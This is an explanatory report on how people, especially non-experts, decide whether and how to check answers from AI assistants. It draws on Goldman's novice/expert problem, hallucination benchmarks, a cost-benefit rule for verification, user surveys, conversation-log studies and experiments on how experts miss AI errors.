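# How people check answers from AI assistants when they lack the knowledge to judge them

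## Why some answers cannot be judged by reading them

An AI assistant is a chatbot or search tool that answers questions in prose written by a large language model, a program with a very large number of adjustable settings. Developers tune these settings by having the program predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, and then train it further to answer questions. People ask assistants about medicines, leases and train connections, often because they don't know the answer. They must then judge the answer without the knowledge that its source seems to have, a problem people faced long before computers.

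The model writes a reply one word at a time, each time picking a likely next word. No step in this process checks whether the finished sentence is true. If a fact appeared many times in the training text, the likely wording is usually correct. If the fact was rare or has changed recently, the model can still produce likely wording, but it may be false. For example, it might give a museum's hours as "Tuesday to Sunday, 10 to 6" because museum hours often take that form, even if this museum's hours are different. A false statement that an assistant presents as fact in plausible wording is called a hallucination. Its grammar and detail come from the same process that produces the true statements around it.

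A model can also decline to answer, and how readily it does so is partly separate from how much it has learned. *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests what models can recall about a large set of entities, compares two small, older models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They showed the same breadth of knowledge, each giving descriptions that matched the reference in 38.8% of cases. Llama gave false descriptions in 30% of cases and declined the rest. Gemma gave false ones almost twice as often, in 58.7% of cases, and hardly ever declined. Declining also has a drawback, since GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each left about half the questions on the same test unanswered.

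In this report, an expert is someone who knows the subject of the question, and a newcomer is someone who doesn't, however skilled she is in other fields. A heart surgeon asking about tenancy law is a newcomer. An expert can spot many errors immediately by comparing the answer with what she already knows. A newcomer lacks that knowledge, so she has to check, or verify, the answer by looking for evidence of whether it is true, beyond how convincing it sounds.

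Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to plan four days in a coastal city she has never visited. The itinerary contains 20 factual claims about details such as opening hours, ferry times and walking routes. Seventeen are true and three are false, including the claim that the city museum is open on Monday, when it is closed. All 20 are stated with the same confidence, so she cannot identify the false ones by rereading the plan.

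### What a novice has to go on

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a person can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001) takes up the same puzzle for a novice who hears two supposed experts contradict each other and has no time to become an expert herself. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later critique, grants that Goldman had very good reasons to reject having her settle the question on her own, because training gives the experts an advantage that a novice by definition lacks. She has to judge the experts instead. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had described a layperson's trust in experts as blind. Goldman replies that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a conclusion can still have reasons to think the expert has good ones.

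Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust: the arguments they offer, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties, signs of interest or bias, and track record. The novice also benefits from something he doesn't list, which is knowing that the experts disagree. An AI assistant usually gives only one answer, so its user doesn't see a disagreement that would prompt doubt.

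An expert's arguments help a novice less than one might hope, even when the expert is human. Goldman separates exoteric statements, whose truth the novice can find out, from esoteric ones, whose truth she can't, and he presumes that much of an expert's argument is esoteric. She can still watch two experts debate. If one rebuts every point and the other leaves points unanswered, that is a modest sign that the first has more expertise. Goldman is much warier of relying on quickness and smoothness, because well-coached witnesses have those too. With an AI assistant, this kind of evidence loses most of its value, because there is normally no debate to watch and the assistant produces quick, smooth prose by default. Goldman also notes that the novice can't understand some esoteric statements, while she understands others perfectly well and still can't assess them. An assistant will put almost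 anything into plain words on request, which helps readers understand a statement but not assess it, and also removes the jargon that would have warned them they were out of their depth.

Agreement looks sturdier, and here Goldman is at his most exact. Let H be the disputed claim. On learning that expert X believes H, the novice should multiply her odds on H by

P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false).

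If a second expert Y concurs, she should multiply again by

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false).

Suppose X endorses 80% of true claims of this sort and 20% of false ones. The first ratio is then 4, so X's endorsement turns even odds into 4 to 1. If Y is equally accurate and judges the claim independently, the second ratio is also 4, and Y's endorsement raises the odds to 16 to 1. If Y believes whatever X believes, both probabilities in the second ratio are 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1. They also stay there if Y repeats X only 80% of the time, regardless of whether X is right.

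The philosopher David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea, but objects that Goldman's principle fails in general and that Goldman's formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic seems correct if Y is as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right. But it is open to dispute when a novice may assume this about a given Y. The question matters for AI assistants because two models that learned from much the same text may make the same mistakes.

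Third parties vouch for human experts largely through credentials. According to Goldman, credentials count because the certifiers have made sure that the trainee commands the field's methods and basic facts. The closest equivalent for an assistant is its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions that outside firms put to each new model. A benchmark can include thousands of questions with published results, so it provides more information than a diploma. The score is an average over many subjects, though, and the traveller wants to know about one museum. A pharmacist who has mastered the difficult drug interactions almost certainly knows the easy ones, but it is much less clear that a model's score supports that kind of inference.

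A person's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to find out about them. Goldman cites research on published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A reader can look up who sponsored a study. An assistant isn't paid to claim that the museum opens on Monday, so there is no direct financial motive to mislead. But its developer has commercial interests, and a reader can't tell from an answer whether they shaped the training. Goldman thought that novices would find a bias running through a whole discipline harder to detect than one person's financial stake, and a slant that training has put into all of a model's answers seems more like a discipline-wide bias.

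That leaves the expert's track record, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that she can check some of an expert's past answers without having the expert's knowledge, because a statement is esoteric only from a particular standpoint. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the street there will be able to tell. Someone who repeatedly makes such statements and turns out to be right earns the trust of people who could not have made them.

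This carries over to assistants better than the other four do. The traveller can ask the assistant about her home town, or recall how its advice for her last trip turned out. But a good record on restaurants may be little evidence that it is reliable on medicines. A developer can also replace the model overnight and keep the same name, a problem that hardly arises with human experts.

### Three kinds of claim

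The eclipse example suggests a way to sort the claims in an answer, by what it would take for an outsider to settle them.

Some claims are easy to check without expert knowledge. It takes a minute to find out from a museum's website whether it opens on Monday, or to look up the price of a ferry. A newcomer needs about as much time, effort and money for these checks as an expert would. An assistant working from memory is also badly placed to make such claims. Goldman imagines someone resting in a parked car with their eyes closed, who hears a voice describing the passing traffic, believes it, and then looks up to find that the speaker is blindfolded. A model that gives this week's opening hours without a web search is in roughly the same position as that speaker.

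Other claims take expertise to check. The traveller reads in her itinerary that a certain seasickness tablet is safe with her blood-pressure medicine. She understands the sentence and can find the leaflet for each drug, but she needs a pharmacist to work out whether a warning in one of them applies to her dose and medical history. The pharmacist may find the claim as easy to check as the museum's hours.

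Some claims can be checked only by acting on them, and others can never be checked. If an assistant tells a traveler that twenty minutes is enough to get from the train to the ferry, she will find out whether that is true on the quay, when it is too late to plan differently. If she takes the later ferry, she cannot check a claim that the earlier one would have been more crowded. Such claims also make it hard to judge the assistant by its track record, because a traveler who misses the ferry may blame the train rather than the assistant.

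Suppose, again for illustration, that 12 of the itinerary's 20 claims are easy to check, three need expertise, and five can be settled only by later events or not at all.

### How often current assistants err

Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, runs a test of factual recall called AA-Omniscience, with questions from major industries and academic disciplines. If a test counts only right answers, a model can expect a higher score from guessing than from declining to answer, because a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average and declining scores nothing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, describes a main score that gives a wrong answer less credit than declining. The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly where it gave a wrong answer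 instead of declining.

In mid-November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put that rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put it at 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

Astra's 59% is the share of false answers among the questions it didn't get right, not among all its answers. Carbon, for example, answered 58% of the questions correctly and missed 42%. It gave false answers to 11% of those it missed, or about five questions in every hundred, and gave no answer to about 37. The firm's article gives no accuracy figure for Opus 5.5, but it gives an overall score of 48. The overall scores for Carbon (54) and Argon (46) equal, within rounding, the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage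 answered falsely. If the same rule holds for Opus, the rest of its figures can be worked out.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Declined, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 37% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% | about 21% |

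GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on accuracy, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. By this estimate, it failed to answer at most about 35% of the questions correctly, and gave false answers to no more than about a fifth of all questions.

The last column matters most to someone who already has an answer, and Argon and Opus differ roughly fivefold on it. Opus gets many more questions right than Argon. Which assistant is better therefore depends partly on who is asking. An expert who will spot most of the errors might reasonably prefer Opus, while a newcomer who will spot few of them benefits more from a model that declines to answer.

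These figures don't measure the chance that a given line of the itinerary is false. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes a test of 3,000 private questions that models answer without tools, including web search. For the current version, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished leading models. The test is deliberately harder than everyday use, so it is better evidence of what a model does when it doesn't know an answer than of how often a traveller will ask a question it can't answer.

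### Trusting too much and too little

Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, as when a traveller goes to a museum on Monday because the assistant said it would be open, and finds it closed. Underreliance is rejecting a correct answer, as when she doubts the ferry time it gave her and pays for a taxi around the bay. Calibrated trust rises and falls with how often the assistant is right about that kind of question. She trusts it on where the cathedral is but looks up the opening hours herself, because it has been wrong about those before.

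Rejecting every answer doesn't solve the problem, since in the example of 17 true claims and three false ones, a traveller who did so would avoid three errors but make 17. The traveller needs a sense of how reliable this assistant is on this kind of question, which is harder to get, and the record it is based on can quickly become outdated. The hallucination rate rose from 50% for GPT-6 Astra to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 4% for Argon to 11% for Carbon. *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google replaced Argon with a newer model, Gemini 4 Neon, in its Gemini app in November 2026. Anyone who had learned to rely on Argon, which had the lowest hallucination rate Artificial Analysis had measured, was now reading answers from a different model in the same app. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026)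 counts Neon as Google's fourth model in seven weeks and covers its price and speed in detail, but doesn't give a hallucination rate.

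## Deciding which answers to check

The traveller would need an hour to look up the 12 easy claims in her itinerary, at five minutes each. The three that need expertise would take longer or cost money. Few people will spend that long on a plan they requested to save time, so most check some claims and act on the rest. How well this works depends on which claims they check.

### When a check is worth its cost

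A check is worth making if it saves more, on average, than it costs. Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, and L the loss the traveller avoids if she finds the error in time. If she acts on the answer unchecked, she loses p × L on average. If she checks, she pays the checking cost c, which is the time, effort and money the check takes. She catches a wrong answer with probability d. Otherwise the wrong answer survives the check, which is called a false pass, and she loses L anyway. The check can also mislead her about a right answer: with probability f she rejects it, at a cost of R. Her average loss with a check is therefore

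c + p × (1 − d) × L + (1 − p) × f × R.

This is less than p × L, so the check pays, when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × R.

Suppose the assistant tells her she doesn't need a visa. If it is wrong and she relies on it, she will lose a £1,500 holiday. (All the numbers in this example and the next are invented.) If p is 5% and d is 90%, the left side is 0.05 × 0.9 × £1,500, or £67.50. Reading the official page takes five minutes, which costs £1.25 if she values her time at £15 an hour. If the assistant is right, there is perhaps a 2% chance that she misreads the page and pays £50 for a visa she doesn't need, which adds 0.95 × 0.02 × £50, or 95p. She should check, because the total of £2.20 is less than £67.50.

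Suppose the assistant gives her a restaurant's opening hours, and a mistake would cost her £10 in bus fares and wasted time. If p is 15% and d is 80%, a check saves £1.20 on average. Five minutes of her time is worth more than that, so if the check takes that long, she should go without checking. If she can find the hours in one minute, the time costs 25p. When the assistant is right, there is also a 5% chance that an out-of-date listing puts her off going, which would lose her £5. That risk adds 21p on average, so the check is still worth making. The restaurant answer is much less worth checking than the visa answer, even though it is three times as likely to be wrong.

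Solving the rule for p gives the error rate at which a check breaks even:

p = (c + f × R) ÷ (d × L + f × R).

For the visa, the break-even rate is about 0.17%, or one in 600. To justify checking, the traveller only needs to believe that the assistant gets visa rules wrong more often than that, so she doesn't need a good estimate of p. For the restaurant, with a five-minute check, the break-even rate is 18%. This is close enough to the assumed 15% that a slightly different guess would reverse the decision, but very little money depends on it.

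### What people say they do

Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT. One respondent described something close to this rule. They were more likely to verify an answer if an error would have a large impact, if they couldn't judge the answer from their own knowledge, or if it seemed illogical. The impact corresponds to L, and the other two conditions are ways of guessing at p.

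Of the 187 respondents who used AI assistants, 38% said they always verified the answers, 51% did so selectively and 11% never did. A quarter said they adjusted their checking to the consequences of an error. One would verify something for a university essay, while others didn't check general knowledge or simple facts. Some checked only if the answer seemed wrong or unclear, and one described following a gut instinct. Ryser and colleagues attribute most of the failure to check to a lack of knowledge, but the evidence is weak because only 3% of respondents, or about six people, explained why they didn't verify. One of them wrote, "I thought ChatGPT was reputable".

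The survey also measured how hallucinations had affected people's trust. It was unchanged for 49%, slightly lower for 20% and much lower for 31%. Some of the last group had never heard of hallucinations and seem to have lost their trust when they saw the example in the survey. One had been using ChatGPT to summarise a lot of texts and now wondered about giving it up. The figures therefore mix the effect of using an assistant with the effect of reading the survey.

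These are also people's own accounts of their habits, and some respondents who said they always verified answers also admitted to accepting summaries unchecked. Respondents answered in December 2024 and early January 2025, and the ChatGPT models from that time are long out of date.

Ryser and colleagues also repeat a much-quoted finding that 66% of employees rely on the output of assistants without verifying it, which seems to conflict with a survey in which only 11% never verify. The figure comes from Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025). Their study for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, asked employees who use AI at work how often they had relied on its output without evaluating the information. Of these employees, 34% answered "never", 24% "rarely", and 42% between "sometimes" and "very often". The 66% is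 everyone who didn't answer "never", so it includes people who rarely relied on output without evaluating it.

Read this way, the two surveys nearly agree. In one, 34% never skip the evaluation, and in the other, 38% always verify. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* dates its fieldwork, with over 48,000 people in 47 countries, to between November 2024 and January 2025, the same winter as the other survey. The similarity may be partly luck, because a person can "evaluate" an answer by reading it sceptically without verifying it, and habits at work may differ from habits at home. Still, both surveys suggest that roughly a third of users claim to check everything, and that most of the others check sometimes. Occasional checking leaves room for error, and 56% of the employees said that AI had led them to make mistakes in their work.

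More recent surveys have found similar results. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 people, most of them students in technical subjects who used chatbots often. Of these, 67.3% agreed that they double-check information before acting on it. When asked what they always verify, 68.0% chose factual content and 51.6% chose numbers.

In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), respondents agreed only moderately that they often double-check, and on average neither agreed nor disagreed that they check only when something seems obviously false. High-stakes subjects prompted 38.9% of them to double-check. That share is low if the rule is right, because losses vary far more between questions than error rates do. Between the visa and restaurant questions, the error rate (p) differs by a factor of three and the loss (L) by a factor of 150.

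### What conversation logs show

Survey respondents know they should check AI answers, so they may overstate how often they do. Gillespie and colleagues suspect that their respondents played down careless use even though they were anonymous. Records of real conversations avoid this problem because they don't rely on self-reports.

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 489,283 user replies to assistants' answers. The replies came from two collections that run into 2025: ShareChat, which holds conversations that people shared publicly, and WildChat, which holds ChatGPT conversations whose users opted in. A language model labelled a reply as checking if the user asked for evidence or confirmation (for example, "Are you sure?"), as challenging if the user disputed the answer or offered a correction, and as accepting if the user simply carried on. A human reviewer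 looked at 200 checking replies and 200 challenging replies, and agreed with 89% of the checking labels and 92% of the challenging ones.

When users replied to a claim or recommendation they could have checked, they checked or challenged it 28.7% of the time. The rate was 30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat. After users accepted an answer, their next reply was a check 8.2% of the time and a challenge 10.1% of the time.

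The questioning also varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such replies, users questioned 70% or more of the answers. Conversations that began with a request for technical help were more than twice as likely to fall into this group as those that began with a writing task (14.0% against 5.2%). One likely reason is that users discover the assistant's error when they run broken code.

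Comparing the 28.7% with the 38% who say they always verify doesn't show that people exaggerate, because the first is a share of replies and the second a share of people. The logs also don't record most of what a careful user would do. If the traveller opens the museum's website and finds that the assistant was right, she has no reason to mention it, and her next message counts as accepting the answer. If she reads the opening hours and closes the window, there is no next message, and Biswas and Lin leave the answer out, which probably excludes a lot of quick factual questions.

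The 28.7% also includes some things that are hardly checks. A user who writes "no, it's Tuesday" may have already known the answer, and one who asks "Are you sure?" gets a reply from the same assistant that may have made the mistake.

In the logs, users let about seven in ten checkable answers pass without questioning them. If a third of users really verify everything, they must do most of that checking outside the conversation. This fits *When Should I Trust This?*, in which looking up more information online was among the most common ways of checking.

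### What sets off a check

To see checks made outside the chat, researchers have to record what people do there. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant diversity after Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot, press a button for a web search or open any other page, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

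People seem to think their checking is more selective than it is. When Yazan and colleagues asked participants how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking under certain conditions. But most participants did the same thing for all six questions: 82 opened at least one page that wasn't an AI tool every time, and 63 never opened one. Only 54 opened one for some questions and not others. At least 61 of the 115 must therefore have opened ordinary web pages either every time or never, although some may have varied their use of other AI tools.

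The accuracy of the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on whether people looked elsewhere. They were somewhat more likely to open ordinary web pages if they thought the question was hard for the chatbot, and much less likely if they trusted chatbots in general. Participants gave both ratings after searching, so it is unclear whether their views influenced their searching or their searching influenced their views. Someone who had just caught the chatbot in three errors, for example, would presumably report less trust in chatbots.

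The experiment is also poor evidence on how people respond to stakes. A right answer earned a 10p bonus and the chatbot was wrong half the time, so a check could earn at most 5p on average. Under the rule, almost nobody should have checked for the money. The 82 people who always checked may have been curious or conscientious, or may have felt that the researchers were paying for their time anyway. People who agree to install a tracking extension may also be atypical.

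Other evidence on trust is mixed. Gillespie and colleagues found that employees with more trust in AI at work engaged less critically with it, while those who knew more about AI engaged more critically. Pyae found no detectable link between trust and double-checking, with a correlation of 0.01. That result is uncertain because Pyae measured trust and checking with one question each, and excluding five people who had given identical answers throughout changed the correlation to −0.12, which is compatible with either no link or a modest negative one. On balance, trust probably discourages checking, but how strongly is uncertain.

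How much people trust chatbots matters when they decide which answers to check. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey that asked 2,002 adults about the accuracy of chatbot information on various topics.

| Topic | Trust at least somewhat | Trust very much |
|---|---|---|
| Public services | 70.8% | 23.5% |
| Climate change | 69.8% | 24.4% |
| Legal matters | 69.0% | 18.7% |
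| Health issues | 66.9% | 18.0% |
| Elections | 63.0% | 15.6% |
| Personal relationships | 37.6% | 9.7% |

People's trust in AI assistants differs little between topics, apart from personal relationships. This may be reasonable, even though an error about medicine can do far more harm than one about bin collections, because the possible harm should affect whether people check an answer, not how much they trust the assistant. Someone can trust an assistant "somewhat" on health and still look up every dose.

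Regular use was by far the strongest predictor of trust, perhaps because people learn from experience that the answers are good, or because people who trust chatbots use them more. The respondents came from an online panel and are probably more comfortable with chatbots than the British public.

### Where the rule fails people

Applying the rule requires five probabilities and costs besides the cost of checking, and a newcomer may not know any of them. The most obvious gap is p, the chance of error, because neither a benchmark score nor the assistant's record on other subjects establishes it for a single claim about visas. So people check what looks wrong, although a newcomer often lacks the knowledge to notice an error. Of Ryser and colleagues' respondents who had met hallucinations, more than half said they had recognised them by the poor quality of the content. They could not report hallucinations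 that read well enough to escape their notice. One respondent had noticed no hallucinations but could not rule them out.

A little familiarity with a topic may even make people worse at judging answers. When the chatbot in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues was wrong, participants who felt more familiar with the topic were more likely to agree with it and less likely to choose the right answer. Few participants felt very familiar with any of the topics, so the result is weak evidence about real experts. But it suggests that newcomers shouldn't skip a check just because a subject feels vaguely familiar.

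Suspicion also does harm when the answer is right. For each standard deviation increase in how hard participants thought a question was for the chatbot, their odds of choosing correctly were about 2.5 times as high when the chatbot was wrong, but only about a fifth as high when it was right. Right and wrong answers were equally common in the experiment. When an assistant is usually right, suspecting every answer does harm much more often, which is why the rule includes the term for wrongly rejected answers.

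The chance d that a check catches an error can also be much lower than people assume. In the same experiment, opening more ordinary web pages did not predict better answers. Yazan and colleagues had chosen the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading ones in search results, so a quick search was likely to turn up the same mistake. Checking a government's own page on its visa rules should catch far more errors, but the traveller has to know to look there.

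She often knows what she stands to lose, and then the break-even calculation helps a great deal. If a mistake would ruin the trip, almost any plausible error rate justifies five minutes of checking. She can therefore rank the claims by how much harm an error would do and check the most harmful first, without waiting for one to look odd.

But judging the loss can take expertise too. The line in her itinerary about the seasickness tablet looks minor next to the flights and the hotel, but a pharmacist would see at once that it might be the most dangerous of the 20 claims. For a newcomer in medicine or law, it may be safer to assume that an error in an unfamiliar kind of claim would cause a large loss until someone who knows the subject says otherwise.

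Finally, the rule assumes that people check either now or never, but they also put checks off. The traveller may read that she needs no visa, decide to confirm it later, and book the flights. If there is a 40% chance that she never confirms it, the check is worth £40.50 on average instead of £67.50. Even if she remembers, L is the loss she can still avoid, and it shrinks as the departure date approaches. If she finds out the evening before her flight that she needs a visa, and the visa takes two weeks, the check has saved her little more than the journey to the airport. The best time to check the restaurant's hours, however, is the day she wants to eat there, because they may change before then.

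## How checking differs for experts and newcomers

A pharmacist would notice the line about the seasickness tablet, but the traveller would probably miss it. If something prompted her to check it, she would take longer than the pharmacist and be less likely to reach the right answer. Expertise helps at nearly every stage of a check, but experts also miss errors that one would expect them to catch.

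### The five jobs in a check

Checking a claim involves five tasks: becoming suspicious of it, finding a source, judging the source, comparing the source with the claim, and knowing when to stop. Here is how each might go for the claim that the tablet is safe with the traveller's blood-pressure medicine.

| Job | The pharmacist, mostly from memory | The traveller, by searching |
|---|---|---|
| Becoming suspicious | Knows that drugs of this kind can interact, so the word "safe" stands out | Sees an ordinary sentence and needs some other reason to check it |
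| Finding a source | Opens the reference work she uses every day | Searches for two brand names and gets shops, forums and leaflets |
| Judging the source | Knows who writes it and how often they revise it | Has to find out who runs each website and whether its advice is current |
| Comparing it with the claim | Knows whether a general warning covers this drug at this dose | Has to learn what type of drug she takes before she can apply the warning |
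| Knowing when to stop | Knows which entry settles the question | Can't tell whether the next page would contradict the last one |

People often check an answer only if they suspect it. Catching the error then depends on the other four jobs, and a failure at any of them can ruin the check. Suppose, using invented rates, that a checker does each of the four properly nine times in ten when the earlier ones went well. She then catches about 66% (0.9⁴) of the errors she looks into. At seven times in ten, she catches about 24%. A newcomer who is only somewhat worse than an expert at each job can therefore be much worse at checking.

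The gap nearly disappears for claims like the museum's hours, which anyone can check.

### What makes researchers check

Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (*Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, 2026) watched 16 academic researchers use AI assistants for tasks they had already planned to do. Each participant thought aloud for half an hour and then answered questions about what they had done. They knew the study was about looking for information, but not that it was about checking. Eleven were PhD students and five were postdoctoral researchers. Ten had worked on their topic for a year or less, so many were skilled at research but fairly new to the subject. Most used ChatGPT with GPT-4o, which is now well out of date.

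Visani Scozzi and colleagues identify seven factors that affected whether participants checked an answer. The one most closely tied to expertise is how accurate the answer seemed. All 16 participants judged this using what they already knew, and they often checked when something didn't seem to match. One noticed that ChatGPT had merged two items from a list in a paper. Another doubted a summary because it didn't use the authors' language. Neatly formatted references reassured some participants, while others had become warier after seeing invented ones.

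Participants who were new to a topic often didn't check answers at all. They knew less that could contradict a false statement, and one admitted accepting information if it sounded plausible. Participants checked parts of summaries of papers they knew, but often accepted summaries of papers they hadn't read. Knowledge could also lead people to accept an answer. One participant recognised the concept of intersectionality in a reply and decided to build on it without further checking, intending to consult digital libraries later.

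This contrast between people who knew a topic and people who didn't comes from observing a few participants, without counting how often each group checked. Visani Scozzi and colleagues also acknowledge that thinking aloud misses most of the quick, unspoken decisions to accept an answer, so both groups probably skipped more checks than the recordings show.

Checking also depended on the type of task. Participants searching for literature followed links and looked papers up, whereas two who wanted ideas for research proposals didn't check the sources behind those ideas. How important checking seemed also mattered. Six participants put it off until they needed the information for something like a thesis or a finished dataset, so they may never check some answers.

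Participants also considered whether a check was worth the effort. One saw that ChatGPT had written "GPT-4" where the paper said "GPT-4V", and let it pass because the difference didn't matter to her. But she did look into where the paper's data came from, because her main aim was to understand the dataset. Six participants noticed inaccuracies and accepted them anyway.

The fifth factor was trust in the assistant. Nine participants said they didn't trust these tools but used them because they were useful. Trust could also build within a conversation. A data scientist who had received inaccurate quotations before checked one and found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph. The data scientist then accepted the next two quotations without checking them.

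### The illusion of relevance

An answer can be free of false statements and still not address the question. The assistants in the study often began by paraphrasing the prompt, then listed sources whose titles seemed to fit. Echoing the prompt made the answer seem to address it, an effect Visani Scozzi and colleagues call an "illusion of relevance." One participant asked about a particular impairment, and the reply mentioned it at the top but then gave results for blind people. Another found that a paper with a relevant title had nothing to do with her question, and said she couldn't have known this without checking the paper.

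The remaining factor, which the study calls conversation integrity, is whether the replies fit together. One participant wanted papers on the use of storytelling in designing for health conditions. When the second reply didn't focus on storytelling, he reread the conversation and wondered whether his use of the word "narratives" was to blame. He then saw that the problem had started with the first reply, which mentioned storytelling in its opening paragraph but didn't suggest any papers about it.

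Visani Scozzi and colleagues compare the way assistants restate questions with human conversation, in which someone who repeats a question back gives the other person a chance to correct them. An assistant restates the question and then answers without waiting for a correction, so the restatement is poor evidence that the rest of the answer will match it. One participant had learned to ignore the first paragraph. A newcomer can easily do the same, but still has to judge whether the remaining paragraphs answer the question, which can take knowledge of the subject.

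### How the checks failed

Even after participants became suspicious, each of the other parts of checking could go wrong. The most common strategies began with finding a source, often by asking the assistant for one. A participant working in a new research area asked three times and received invented references in a proper academic format, along with the same two links, which were only partly relevant. Other participants followed links to missing or wrong pages.

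Several participants looked up references in Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, to see whether they were real. This is a good way to expose an invented paper, but the claim it was cited for may still be true. The researcher then has to find another source, which is much easier for someone who already knows the main papers in the field.

Participants also assessed the authority of sources, and discarded blogs and Wikipedia. The assistants' replies rarely included enough information to judge authority, so participants turned to outside tools. One looked up authors in a directory of computer science publications. Another rejected a paper because its journal didn't sound highly ranked, a rough guess at quality. Although he distrusted the assistant, he believed a research tool's label that wrongly described another paper as a systematic review, and rejected the paper because he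 wasn't interested in that type of study.

People often checked a claim against its source by searching the document for the assistant's words. The data scientist searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and found nothing, then dropped "theory" and found the passage. This failed for others because they couldn't remember the exact wording or the assistant had rephrased the source. An expert can guess which terms the source would use, but a newcomer who finds no match can't easily tell whether the claim is false or just worded differently.

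Asking the assistant a more focused question sometimes helped, as when one participant wanted to know whether a paper included a particular term. Another participant asked Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, why it had described an example as a deductive inference, but the reply didn't clear up the confusion. That participant went back to a paper they already knew and trusted, which a complete newcomer couldn't do. A few participants compared answers from different assistants, and one was somewhat reassured to find a point in common. But two assistants can make the same mistake, so people who stop checking when answers agree may accept a wrong one.

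### What experts miss

If knowledge makes people check answers, experts should be fairly safe from errors in their own subjects. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, under conditions that favored the experts about as much as possible. They asked ten NASA scientists and engineers, with 10 to 45 years of research experience, to judge an assistant's answers about papers the participants had written.

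The experts were good at spotting substantive errors. Without prompting, all ten noticed places where the assistant had misinterpreted their work, and eight noticed wrong details. One expert saw at once that the assistant had explained a diffractive optic in terms of reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion but left out diffraction, the principle that gives the device its name. That explanation would have sounded suitably technical to a newcomer.

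Only one of the ten experts set out to check the citations. Others found citation errors by accident, including one who noticed a mistake in their own name. The experts then reviewed the answers again using a checklist of 34 questions about possible errors. According to the study's tally, eight of them identified invented citation details at that stage, although the text mentions only five.

The experts probably remembered what their papers had found, but not every page number and co-author in the reference lists, so a wrong page number didn't clash with anything they knew. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that the experts also didn't know that assistants commonly invent citations, and had little time to check them in a two-hour session. The checklist may have helped less than it seems, since no comparison group took a second look without it. The assistant also ran on a small, older model,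 so its error rate is a poor guide to that of current ones.

Few people ask an assistant about papers they wrote themselves. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *DeepFact*, recruiting PhD students to check long research reports that AI agents had compiled from the web. Each student had published in the field, written their own questions, and chosen the reports they felt most confident checking. To receive full pay, they had to pass a hidden test made up of claims with known answers, mixed in with the other claims.

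The students judged only 60.8% of these claims correctly, despite reporting high confidence. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 84%, because 120 of the 143 hidden claims were false. If the score simply counts claims as supported or unsupported, the students made 56 mistakes, and at least 33 of those must have been false claims that they accepted.

The students did much better after an AI checker gave them its verdict and reasons, with a warning that it could be wrong. After one round, their accuracy rose to about 80%, higher than both their earlier score and the checker's 73%. After two more rounds with stronger checkers, it reached 90.9%. Rereading alone doesn't seem to explain the first improvement, because no student corrected a mistake that the checker had also made. When a student had been right and the checker was wrong, the student kept the right answer about five times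 in six. These experts seem to have been better at weighing evidence they were given than at finding it themselves, at least when they had 40 claims per report to check.

Having the evidence isn't always enough to catch a wrong answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% among the moderately experienced and 45.5% among the very experienced.

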